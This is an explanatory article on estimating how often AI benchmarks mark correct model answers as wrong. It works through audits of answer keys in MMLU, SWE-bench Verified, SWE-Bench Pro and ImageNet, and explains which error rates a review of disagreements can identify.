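# Estimating how often correct AI answers are marked wrong by reviewing disagreements with the answer key

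## What a false failure is and which rates can be asked for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with recorded answers, and a program scores a model by comparing its answers with the recorded ones. Some recorded answers are wrong, so a model that answers those questions correctly loses points. One question in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The recorded answer is that both fall. *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that all twelve models tested by Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, instead answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, so none got credit. Theirs is the textbook answer, because the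 purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports, leaving GDP unchanged.

An *answer key* is the recorded standard that a program scores an output against. It can be a correct option, as in MMLU, a reference answer such as a number or a formula, or a set of software tests that the model's code must pass. A *marked failure* is an output that the program scores as wrong because it disagrees with the key, and a *false failure* is a marked failure that is actually correct. In reinforcement learning, where a checking program (a "verifier") rewards a model for correct outputs during training, researchers call false failures "false negatives". *TinyV* (2025) studies how common these are in mathematical tasks and how they affect training.

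When the key is a set of tests, a false failure can happen because the tests require something the task description leaves out, rather than because an option is misprinted. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one task, pylint-4551, whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. If a model solves the problem with a function of another name, the tests stop with an import error. In another task, the original code change fixed three separate issues and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one, so models often fix that issue correctly and still fail.

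A false failure can also occur when the key is right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a question about the tension in a rope around three balls. The reference answer is √6·P/18, and the model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. The model scored zero because the scoring program measures how far apart two expressions are as written. Stanford AI Lab gives a simpler example, a program that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". It checked the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and found that about 30 were flawed. Grading faults of this sort made up 93% of the flaws.

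Benchmark errors can be common even when experts wrote and vetted the questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation's 12 June 2026 update to FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

Errors in an answer key lower scores and also make real failures hard to see. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, when they revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. On the cleaned questions, the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-level word problems.

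Someone has to review the marked failures to learn how many are false. *Adjudication* is a fresh judgement of whether the key, the model, both or neither is right on an item. It is slow work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. Many audits therefore send adjudicators only the items on which the model and the key disagree, or a sample of them. For four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the program had scored every attempt by one model as wrong, citing the burden on the experts.

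### The possible cases

An adjudicator reviewing a disagreement can reach several verdicts, only some of which make it a false failure. Answers that agree with the key can also be marked incorrectly, but a review of disagreements doesn't cover them.

| Model and key | Answer key | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree (marked failure) | Right | Wrong | Genuine failure |
| Disagree | Wrong | Right | False failure |
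| Disagree | Wrong | Wrong in another way | Genuine failure, although the key is wrong too |
| Disagree | One of several defensible answers, or the question is too vague | Depends on the output | False failure if the output is also defensible; no verdict if the question is too vague |
| Disagree in form only | Right | Right | False failure through a fault of the grader |
| Agree (pass) | Right | Right | Correct pass |
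| Agree | Wrong | The same wrong answer | Shared error: the wrong output passes |

A *key error* is an item whose answer key is wrong, whatever the model answered. Key errors appear in three rows of the table, but only one of those rows describes a false failure. The cause is often a simple mistake. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) lists parsing errors, where the question's source gives B as the answer but MMLU records C, as well as harder cases such as questions that lack necessary context.

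Yue and Vance gave the twelve models 5,406 MMLU questions, and on 69 of them all twelve chose the same option against the key. Adjudication settled 63 of these and left six unresolved. The key was wrong on all 63, and the models were right on 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts picked an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen. So even in a set that looks about as favourable to the models as one could construct, there were slightly more key errors (63) than questions with false failures (61).

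Questions with no single right answer cause more trouble than this example suggests. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor (Claude Opus 5.5) judged the keys of several hundred medical questions without seeing any model's answer. Among the 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed with each other, it ultimately upheld an objection to 60. It rated four of those keys as wrong and two as outdated, found an equally defensible alternative to another 15, and judged the other 39 questions ambiguous or flawed. The same judgements therefore give six errors if only wrong and outdated keys count, or 60 if every defective item does.

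An audit therefore needs a rule for such items before adjudication starts. One workable rule is to count an output as correct if the adjudicator accepts it as an answer to the question as written, and to set the item aside if the question is too vague to judge any answer. *The Shared Word* (2026) follows the first half of this rule for Dutch puzzles that ask for one word fitting three clues. Reviewers accepted other words that fit all three, added them to the key and rescored every experiment. They could not read all 18,866 distinct answers marked wrong, so they reviewed a few models in full and otherwise checked only answers that occurred at least six times.

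### Counting items and counting outputs

Key errors are counted per item and false failures per output, meaning one model's answer to one item. The 61 MMLU questions on which Yue and Vance's twelve models were right but marked wrong produced 732 false failures. Multiplying 61 by twelve worked only because all twelve models gave the same answer to each question and somebody judged that answer correct. A failed output on a defective item can still be wrong. For example, a program with a real bug will also fail a test that looks for the wrong function name.

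The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives an example from January 2026, when the organisation found faults in two problems of its hardest set. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-grade the old answers, and it found that five model configurations had solved the problem. The other fault was in the problem statement. Re-grading would have made no sense there, because the models had answered a different question from the intended one. Epoch AI corrected the statement and re-ran every model that had scored above 10% on the set, and only two got the corrected problem right. If it had instead given credit to every model that failed the flawed version, some of that credit would have gone to models that could not solve the problem. For the same reason, the 42% from June 2026, which is a share of problems, does not show how many failed answers were correct.

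*From Small to Large* supports the same conclusion. It contains 94 questions that none of its twelve models solved and on which at least eight of them agreed on one answer other than the key's. The auditor's objection to the key stood in 59 of these, but its own answer matched the models' shared answer in only 45. One should expect a gap of this kind, but the exact numbers call for some caution because the auditor was itself an AI system and clinicians have yet to review the flagged questions.

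A failure attributed to the benchmark is not necessarily a false failure, because the model's answer may also have been wrong. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, experts reviewed 152 apparent failures on three physics benchmarks that draw on public exercises and examinations. They attributed 148 (97%) to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model, but 97% is not the share of false failures. The experts first checked the problem statement and the reference solution, and if either was defective, they recorded a benchmark error without judging the model's answer. On one of the three benchmarks, UGPhysics, 18 of 22 cases were benchmark errors, three were grader errors and one was a model error. The three grader errors are certainly false failures. The other 18 may not be, since the label doesn't show whether the model was right, and some ill-posed questions may have had no right answer.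 The 97% supports Ansari and colleagues' main claim, that these failures are poor evidence against the model, but it is weaker evidence that the model's answers were correct.

A defective item can also favour the model by accepting a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, while others have tests that cover too little and let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, insufficient coverage was the issue human reviewers named most often. Repairing all the broken tasks would raise some scores and lower others.

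### Four rates

Suppose a benchmark has N items and a model gives one output for each. Let D be the number of marked failures and F the number of those that are false. Let S be the number of shared errors, and K the number of key errors among all N items. The model passes N − D items, of which S are wrong, and it has F further correct outputs among its marked failures. The number of outputs that are really correct is therefore C = N − D − S + F. Four quantities follow:

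- False-failure share = F / D
- False-failure rate = F / C
- Key-error rate = K / N
- Corrected accuracy = C / N

The *false-failure share* is the share of outputs marked wrong that are actually correct. Someone reading a list of a model's mistakes needs this figure to judge how many are real. The *false-failure rate* is the share of all correct outputs that the benchmark marks wrong. It matters to anyone who uses the scoring program to measure models or to reward them in training. Statisticians who study medical tests would call the false-failure share the false omission rate and the false-failure rate the false-negative rate. The *key-error rate* describes the benchmark and does not depend on any model. *Corrected accuracy* is the score the model would have had if every output had been marked correctly.

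People confuse these rates, sometimes in print. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model did not consistently solve them over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, but The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. Because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark. The 59.4% figure is also not a false-failure share, because it measures how many of the audited tasks were flawed, not how many of the failed programs worked.

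The figures can differ widely, which is clearest when every item has been checked. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Human annotators have relabelled these images twice, and by the more recent relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images that one standard classifier (ResNet-50) is marked wrong on, and to 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group are marked wrong on. Wrong labels are more common among the failures because a wrong label makes a marked failure very likely, much more so than a right label does. Even the 28% only approximates the classifier's false-failure share, since a classifier can also misread a mislabelled image.

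Estimating the key-error rate requires a different design that draws on all items, regardless of what any model answered. *SALUS* (2026) does this for two benchmarks in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query. It used an automated auditor to examine every task, and corrected for the auditor's mistakes using a random sample of 200 hand-labelled tasks from each benchmark version. The estimated key-error rates were about 37% for the November 2025 version of BIRD (95% interval 30% to 43%) and about 27% for Spider (21% to 33%). Neither figure measures how often a particular model's results include a false failure on these benchmarks.

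Auditors calculate corrected accuracy in different ways. They can change the mark on each false failure and keep all N items, delete the defective items, or repair the defective items and run the models again. Ansari and colleagues report that the average score of GPT-5.6-Sol on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained after review. Both scores may well be accurate, but their difference is not the gain from correcting marks on a fixed set of questions. Some of it could come from removing questions that were hard as well as flawed.

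### A running example

In an invented benchmark of 5,000 questions, a model agrees with the answer key on 4,500 and disagrees on 500, so its recorded accuracy is 90%. The model had high confidence in its answer in 150 of the disagreements and low confidence in the other 350. Suppose for now that 157.5 of the 500 disagreements are false failures. This isn't a whole number because it is an expected count, estimated from separate samples of the high-confidence and low-confidence disagreements.

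The false-failure share is 157.5 / 500, so 31.5% of the outputs marked wrong are correct. If every output that matches the answer key is correct, the total number of correct outputs is 4,500 + 157.5 = 4,657.5, and corrected accuracy is 4,657.5 / 5,000, or 93.15%. The correction raises accuracy by 3.15 percentage points and lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.85%.

On the same assumption, the false-failure rate is 157.5 / 4,657.5, or about 3.4%. "Almost a third of the failures are false" and "the benchmark rejects about one correct answer in thirty" are both fair descriptions of the same results, but readers who saw only the first could form a very different opinion of the benchmark from readers who saw only the second.

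The key-error rate can't be calculated from these numbers alone. It would be 157.5 / 5,000, or 3.15%, if every false failure came from a wrong key and there were no other key errors. Each disagreement on which the key and the model are both wrong would raise it, and grader faults among the false failures would lower it. The corrected accuracy also depends slightly on the method of correction. Deleting the 157.5 items instead of changing their marks gives 4,500 / 4,842.5, or 92.9%.

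All the accuracy figures depend on the 4,500 agreements being correct. Each agreement on a wrong answer would lower the 93.15% accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, while the false-failure share would stay at 31.5%.

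## What a review of disagreements alone can establish

The corrected figures in the running example assumed that all 4,500 answers matching the key were right, though nobody had checked any of them. A review that covers only the 500 disagreements never will. It can still measure some of the four rates, and the case for this has three premises:

1. Every false failure is a disagreement, so all of them lie among the D marked failures.
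2. The auditor can give every marked failure a known, nonzero chance of selection for review.
3. Adjudication reveals whether a selected output is correct.

If all three hold, a sample gives an unbiased estimate of F, the number of false failures. The auditor counts each false failure in the sample as 1/p items, where p was its chance of selection, and adds up the counts. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A false failure with a 0.2 chance of selection counts as five. Over many repeated draws, it would contribute five a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages to one. The expected total is therefore F, whatever made the model and the key disagree. Because D is known exactly from the scoring program, dividing the estimate by D also gives an unbiased estimate of the false-failure share.

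Most of what a review of disagreements can establish depends on choosing them at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing model outputs when human labels are scarce, separates what the labels alone establish from what random sampling adds. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 of the 500 disagreements and finds 31 false failures. If nobody knows how the auditor picked the 100, the other 400 could all be genuine failures or all be false ones, so the false-failure share could be anywhere from 6.2% to 86.2%. If the 100 are a simple random sample, the estimate is 31%, with a margin of error the auditor can calculate.

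### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is true by definition if "disagreement" means that the program scored the output as wrong. It can be false if the auditor defines disagreement another way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a task in which every correct patch (set of code changes) also had to edit a certain data file. The hidden tests came with their own edit to that file, the two edits clashed, and the scoring program recorded a failure without testing the patch. Two models lost 44 runs to clashes of this kind. An auditor who collected only patches that had failed a test would miss these cases, so the list should contain every output with a failing score.

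Fuzzy graders are a harder case because they make mistakes in both directions. Many benchmarks with free-text answers use a language model as the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes such a grader by its sensitivity (the chance that it accepts a correct output) and its specificity (the chance that it rejects a wrong one). The false-failure rate is one minus the sensitivity. The first premise still holds, because a correct output that the grader rejects has a failing score. But the passes now include a second kind of wrong output, which differs from a correct key but which the grader accepts, and S in the formulas has to include these too.

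The error from leaving accepted outputs unreviewed can be small. Suppose there are 2,000 outputs, 90% of them correct, and a grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, one of the settings in that paper's simulations. On average, the grader rejects 360 correct outputs and 160 wrong ones, and accepts 40 wrong ones. A full review of the 520 rejections finds all 360 false failures. An auditor who then assumes that every accepted output is correct estimates a false-failure rate of 19.6%, compared with a true rate of 20%.

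The same output can also receive different scores. Dan and colleagues dropped 16 tasks where the list of graded tests named a whole file, which meant an unrelated or unreliable test in that file could fail a correct patch. An audit of such a benchmark needs one recorded score per output, and its results apply to those scores.

Model outputs are random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When Dan and colleagues ran three models with three sets of tools on 642 tasks, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, and the choice of model explained under 3%. They attribute 65% to variation between runs. A second run would therefore produce a partly different list of marked failures. Reviewing one run gives an unbiased estimate for that run, but to make a claim about the model in general, the auditor has to treat the run as a sample too, for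 instance by running the model several times and drawing outputs from all the runs.

The second premise is easy to satisfy on a benchmark, because the evaluator has every score. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with deployed systems, where conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag. Benchmark repairs sometimes begin with complaints too. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, mention one repair of SWE-Bench Pro that started from 119 publicly reported problem tasks. Nobody knows how likely a broken task is to be reported, so that number can't be scaled up to the whole benchmark.

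Even a careful auditor can leave items off the list from which the sample is drawn (the sampling frame), for example because of crashes. In the tool comparison by Dan and colleagues, the grader crashed in 13 runs after the model had rebuilt a software component, and those runs counted as failures. An automated audit in the same project returned an error on 18 of 731 tasks. Missing items have no chance of selection, so weighting the sample cannot account for them. If 20 of the 500 disagreements in the running example were missing from the frame, the false-failure share would be uncertain by four percentage points even if the auditor reviewed all the others.

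The third premise doesn't account for adjudicators' mistakes. It also requires judging whether each output is correct, which an audit that only identifies faulty items doesn't do.

### Point estimates and bounds

A quantity is *identified* if a complete and error-free review of every disagreement would determine its value. The number of false failures and the false-failure share are identified. For an unidentified quantity, the review gives only a range, and a larger sample won't narrow that range beyond a certain point.

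The key-error rate is in this second group. The review finds the key errors among the disagreements, but the agreements could contain any number of further key errors from zero to N − D. In the running example, if each false failure comes from a wrong key and the other disagreements have correct keys, the key-error rate lies between 3.15% and 93.15%. The upper limit is too high to be useful, so in practice the review provides only a minimum.

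The false-failure rate requires the number of correct agreements, N − D − S. It too has only a minimum in strict logic, reached when S is zero. In practice it is much better behaved than the key-error rate, as one can see by supposing different numbers of shared errors among the 4,500 agreements:

| Shared errors | Correct outputs | False-failure rate | Key-error rate | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
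| 0 | 4,657.5 | 3.38% | 3.15% | 93.15% |
| 45 | 4,612.5 | 3.41% | 4.05% | 92.25% |
| 130 | 4,527.5 | 3.48% | 5.75% | 90.55% |

Shared errors change the false-failure rate much less than the key-error rate, because they reduce a denominator of more than 4,000 in the first and add to a numerator of only 157.5 in the second. Doubling the false-failure rate would take about 2,329 shared errors, more than half of all the agreements. An auditor can therefore report the false-failure rate with a mild assumption about the agreements.

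Estimating a model's corrected accuracy requires a stronger assumption than showing that many of its failures are false, because a review of disagreements misses shared errors, where the model and the answer key give the same wrong answer. In the running example, the gain of 3.15 points shrinks to 0.55 points with 130 shared errors and disappears with about 158. A review of disagreements can therefore show that many of a model's failures are false without showing that the benchmark understates the model's accuracy.

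The false-failure rate is this stable only because the model passes most items. A model that passes 100 of 1,000 items and has 50 false failures has a false-failure rate of 33% if all its passes are correct and 45% if 40 of them are wrong.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they verify only positive results. In many screening trials, only people with a positive test go on to a definitive test such as a biopsy. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that such a trial can't estimate the sensitivity of either test but can estimate the ratio of the two. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, gives an invented example of 82 patients who had both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. The 21 who were negative on both had no biopsy, so the total number of cancers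 is unknown. But 26 patients had cancer and a positive CT scan, and 23 had cancer and a positive MRI scan. The unknown total cancels out of the ratio, so the sensitivity of CT was 26/23, or about 1.13, times that of MRI.

The *capture share* of a selection rule is the share of all key errors in a benchmark that the rule sends to adjudication. If a full review of model A's disagreements with the key finds 60 key errors, and a full review of model B's on the same benchmark finds 40, then A's disagreements have 1.5 times the capture share of B's. Both capture shares remain unknown because the total number of key errors is unknown.

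Guo uses an identity that connects the capture share with the other rates:

share of reviewed items with key errors = key-error rate × capture share / share of items reviewed

The key-error rate equals the share of reviewed items with a wrong key, times the share of all items reviewed, divided by the capture share, which is the fraction of all key errors that fall among the reviewed items. The capture share can't exceed one, so leaving it out gives the minimum key-error rate. This minimum can be far below the true rate. In Guo's ImageNet data, ResNet-50 is marked wrong on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those have wrong labels, which gives a minimum of about 7%. The actual rate is 11.1%. The capture share is therefore about 63%, and a flawless review of all the classifier's failures would still have missed more than a third of the wrong labels.

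### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had already passed one human screening. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers examined each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 came from the rest.

OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, and the engineers found 82 of them (59.4%) defective. Another team rechecked any issue they reported. In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too *narrow*, meaning they required a particular implementation, like the function name in the pylint task. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too *wide*, meaning they checked for functions the description left out. The other seven (5.1%) had miscellaneous problems. OpenAI's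 summary describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct submissions, but only 75 (54.3%) fall into the narrow and wide categories.

The engineers reviewed all 138 tasks, so the number of defective tasks in this group has no sampling error. The false-failure share remains unknown because the engineers judged tasks rather than individual answers, and the 138 tasks are not the failures of any one run.

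The defect rate for the whole benchmark is at least 16.4% (82 / 500). It could be as high as 88.8%, but only if the 362 tasks outside the 138 were all defective too. Where the rate lies in that range depends on the capture share, the fraction of all defective tasks that are among the 138. If that share were half, for example, the rate would be 32.8%.

The defect rate for the whole benchmark could be 59.4% only if the tasks that o3 solved consistently were defective just as often. That is implausible, because a test that demands an unstated detail makes consistent success unlikely. Success is still possible, though, and OpenAI mentions 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI's reviewers considered them nearly unsolvable. The true rate is probably above 16.4% and well below 59.4%.

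Aggarwal and Hu offer more direct evidence. They had two language models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks, and flagged a task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct patch. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23% (95% interval 20% to 27%). Among tasks whose tests were already known to be overspecified or sound, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for both error rates hardly changes the 23%, although the known cases were clear and the pair may do worse on borderline tasks. The pair flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 public submissions had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% had solved, as one would expect from selection by failure.

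The same study comes closer to counting false failures. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the overspecified tests, then regraded 2,186 patches from the same 30 submissions. These patches had failed only the overspecified tests, and 1,331 of them (61%) now passed. The 30 submissions together have 15,000 scores, of which 3,838 are failures. If all 1,331 patches are correct and no other failure is false, the false-failure share is 35% and the false-failure rate is 10.7%. Both figures are rough. They may be too high because loosening a test can let a wrong patch through. When Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The figures may also be too low, because nobody regraded the failures on the remaining tasks and some of those may be false.

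In these submissions, corrected accuracy also depends heavily on the agreements. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that stronger tests reject about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 submissions on the leaderboard at the time. Applying that figure here raises the false-failure rate only from 10.7% to 12.9%. The recorded average accuracy is 74.4%, and crediting the 1,331 patches raises it to 83.3%, but also removing a fifth of the passes lowers it to 68.6%. Whether corrected accuracy is above or below recorded accuracy therefore depends on passing patches, which a review of disagreements doesn't examine.

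### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

In its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI selected tasks differently, using an automated filter that checked the instructions, the model's attempts and the tests. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed only these more closely, in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249. OpenAI divided both counts by all 731 tasks, which gives 27.4% and 34.1%, and summarised them as about 30%.

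The 59.4% from February has a different denominator, the tasks that received a close review. Anyone who sets it beside the 30% will conclude that SWE-Bench Pro is the cleaner benchmark, and the figures with matching denominators point the other way:

| Audit | Tasks reviewed closely | Defective | Share of those reviewed | Minimum for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
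| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and researcher | 286 of 731 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

Even the last column allows only a loose comparison, because the filter could flag a task for having tests that were too weak, which cause false passes rather than false failures. The agents judged weak tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, the two minimums are 23.3% and 24.7%, which are closer to each other and more relevant to false failures.

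OpenAI presents the 30% as an estimate, but the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed further, so strictly it is another minimum. Studies of all 731 tasks give higher figures, partly because they count different things. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 35% for overspecified tests alone, though nobody has measured how often they wrongly flag a sound task on this benchmark. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). About half of those (247) had faults in the grading setup, many of which could be fixed just by running fewer tests, and another 21 had no confirmed defect. Tests that contradicted the instructions or required something unstated were the main problem in 156 tasks (21% of the total).

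Auditing a random sample of all tasks avoids the risk that a filter has excluded faulty ones. The day after OpenAI's February announcement, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. Lenient tests were among the most common problems, and in many tasks the tests barely checked the required function. A review limited to failed outputs would tend to miss this problem, because lenient tests let incorrect outputs pass.

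## Which disagreements to review: one model, any model or every model against the key

When several models have taken a benchmark, an auditor has more than one list of disagreements to choose from. The choice matters because the lists with the highest proportion of wrong keys tend to leave out most of the benchmark's key errors. A *selection rule* decides which items may go to adjudication, and auditors mainly use these:

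- **One model:** review an item if one particular model disagrees with the key.
- **Any model:** review it if at least one of several models disagrees.
- **Majority:** review it if more than half of the models disagree.
- **All models:** review it if every model disagrees, whatever each of them answered.
- **Same other answer:** review it if every model disagrees and they all give the same answer.

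For a fixed group of models, the any-model list contains the majority list, which contains the all-models list, which contains the same-answer list. One model's own list contains the all-models list and is contained in the any-model list, but it can be longer or shorter than the majority list.

### Why a stricter rule gives a purer list and misses more

Suppose a benchmark has N items and K key errors, and a rule selects n items of which k are key errors. Then

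k/n = (K/N) × (k/K) ÷ (n/N)

because K and N cancel on the right. This is Guo's identity again, with k/n as the share of selected items that have wrong keys (the error share) and k/K as the capture share. A rule that selects 20% of the items and 60% of the key errors triples the concentration of key errors, whatever the key-error rate was to begin with.

Making a rule stricter removes items from the list and can't add key errors, so the capture share must fall or stay the same. The proportion of wrong keys on the list rises only if the removed items have wrong keys less often than the remaining ones. This is usually the case, because each model is much more likely to disagree with a key that is wrong. Requiring a second model to disagree therefore removes a larger fraction of the items with correct keys than of those with wrong keys.

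An invented case shows the size of the effect. Of 5,000 items, 200 have wrong keys. Each of three models disagrees with a wrong key 80% of the time and with a right key 10% of the time, and the models' answers are independent of each other. The expected results are:

| Rule | Items selected | Key errors among them | Share with a wrong key | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three disagrees | 1,499 | 198 | 13% | 99% |
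| One particular model disagrees | 640 | 160 | 25% | 80% |
| At least two disagree | 314 | 179 | 57% | 90% |
| All three disagree | 107 | 102 | 96% | 51% |

Requiring the models to agree on the same answer against the key would remove most of the few sound items left in the last row. If three models each pick one of three wrong options at random, they all pick the same one only one time in nine. The requirement would still keep items with a wrong key when the models know the right answer, because they will all pick it.

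The majority rule looks better than the single model here, with a shorter list to review and a higher capture share. That result depends on the models making errors independently, and real models tend to fail on the same items.

### Screening ImageNet with 66 classifiers

Guo measured the trade-off on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where the two human relabellings show which of the key's labels are wrong. For the newer relabelling, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object in every image, and Guo counted a label as wrong if none of the boxed objects belonged to its class. For the older one, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The two relabellings agree on whether the label is right for 86% of the images. The figures below use the newer one unless stated otherwise.

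The study used 103 public classifiers, programs that assign an image to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo used 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels to work out how the error share changes as the rule gets stricter. Guo tested the result on another 22 classifiers that match images to text descriptions and 14 that had first learned from much larger image collections.

The error share rises from the overall 11.1% as the rule gets stricter. The capture shares in the last column are derived from Guo's figures with the identity and do not appear in the study:

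| Rule | Share of images selected | Share of those with a wrong label | Capture share (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 23.5% | 27.6% | 59% |
| At least 40 of 66 are wrong | 14.6% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 are wrong | 11.5% | 42% | 43% |
| Four particular models are all wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% |
| All 66 are wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

The first capture share is slightly below the 63% obtained by rounding ResNet-50's failures to a quarter of the images. ResNet-50's failures contain nearly three times as many of the wrong labels as the images on which all 66 classifiers fail. No rule in the table has a higher capture share than the single model, unlike in the invented case.

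The strict rule is still better for an auditor who wants to find wrong labels with little work. The annotators reached a decision on 1,833 of the images that all 66 classifiers miss, and about 1,120 of those 1,833 have wrong labels. Reviewing 1,833 randomly chosen ResNet-50 failures would turn up about 510 wrong labels.

The list of images that all 66 classifiers got wrong also contains a smaller share of label errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. In that case, almost no correctly labelled image would be on the list, but about 700 are. Most of these show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one that is present but isn't the recorded answer. On 71% of the list's 1,833 images, at least one classifier named a class that the annotators found in the image. A benchmark that accepts any object in the picture would count those answers as correct. Only 11% of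 the list consists of correctly labelled single-object images on which no classifier named anything present, the kind people mean when they call a benchmark hard.

Across 462 rules that differ in the number of models or the number of attempts, the results lie close to one curve. When an auditor tightens the rule by adding models, the capture share is roughly proportional to the 0.58 power of the share of images selected. Halving the list this way multiplies the error share by 1.34 and the capture share by 0.67, so the auditor loses about a third of the key errors in the longer list, compared with half if the list were cut at random.

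Allowing one model more attempts also makes the rule stricter. Guo gave the classifiers randomly cropped versions of each image and kept only images that a classifier got wrong every time. The error share then rises by a factor of 1.49 with each halving. An auditor of a text benchmark could similarly ask the same model each question several times, but Guo's figure comes from images and may not apply to text.

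### Where the curve fails

If the curve held everywhere, an auditor could read the capture share off it and use the identity to turn a review of disagreements into an estimate of the key-error rate. On ImageNet's validation images, the curve predicts the error share well, missing by an average of 2.4 percentage points for each of the two test families of classifiers. It is also off by only 0.1 points for the table's four-model rule, which the builders of the ImageNet-D benchmark used to choose images.

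The curve is less accurate on other images. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 images that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Its key-error rate is 11.9%, close to ImageNet's, but 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabeled, compared with the 46% that the curve predicts. The identity gives a capture share of about 41% for this rule, about twice the figure on ImageNet. An auditor who knew only about the roughly 484 wrong labels among those images and assumed ImageNet's capture share of 21% would estimate a key-error rate of about 23%, nearly double the true rate.

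The curve also predicts too few errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where it is off by an average of 10.1 points. Only 0.8% of the labels in CIFAR-10 disagree with the most common human answer. The strictest rules, using the most accurate classifiers, select 13 to 36 images, and about half of those are mislabelled. Guo attributes this to the classifiers rarely failing on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so that requiring several failures removes nearly all of those images. The same may happen on any benchmark that current models get almost entirely right.

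A stricter selection rule doesn't always raise the share of selected images with wrong labels. ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, was built by letting the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Guo applied a version of this rule to the 10,000 validation images in those classes. With all 1,000 answers allowed, the rule selected 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Limiting the answers to 200 cut the selection to 2.3%, but 24% of those had wrong labels, far below the predicted 60%. The calculated share of all wrong labels that the rule caught fell from about 30% to about 9%.

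The restriction removes confusions with the 800 excluded classes, and these confusions seem about as common for correctly labelled images as for mislabelled ones. Multiple-choice questions restrict the possible answers much more, which is one reason Guo's curve may not apply to them.

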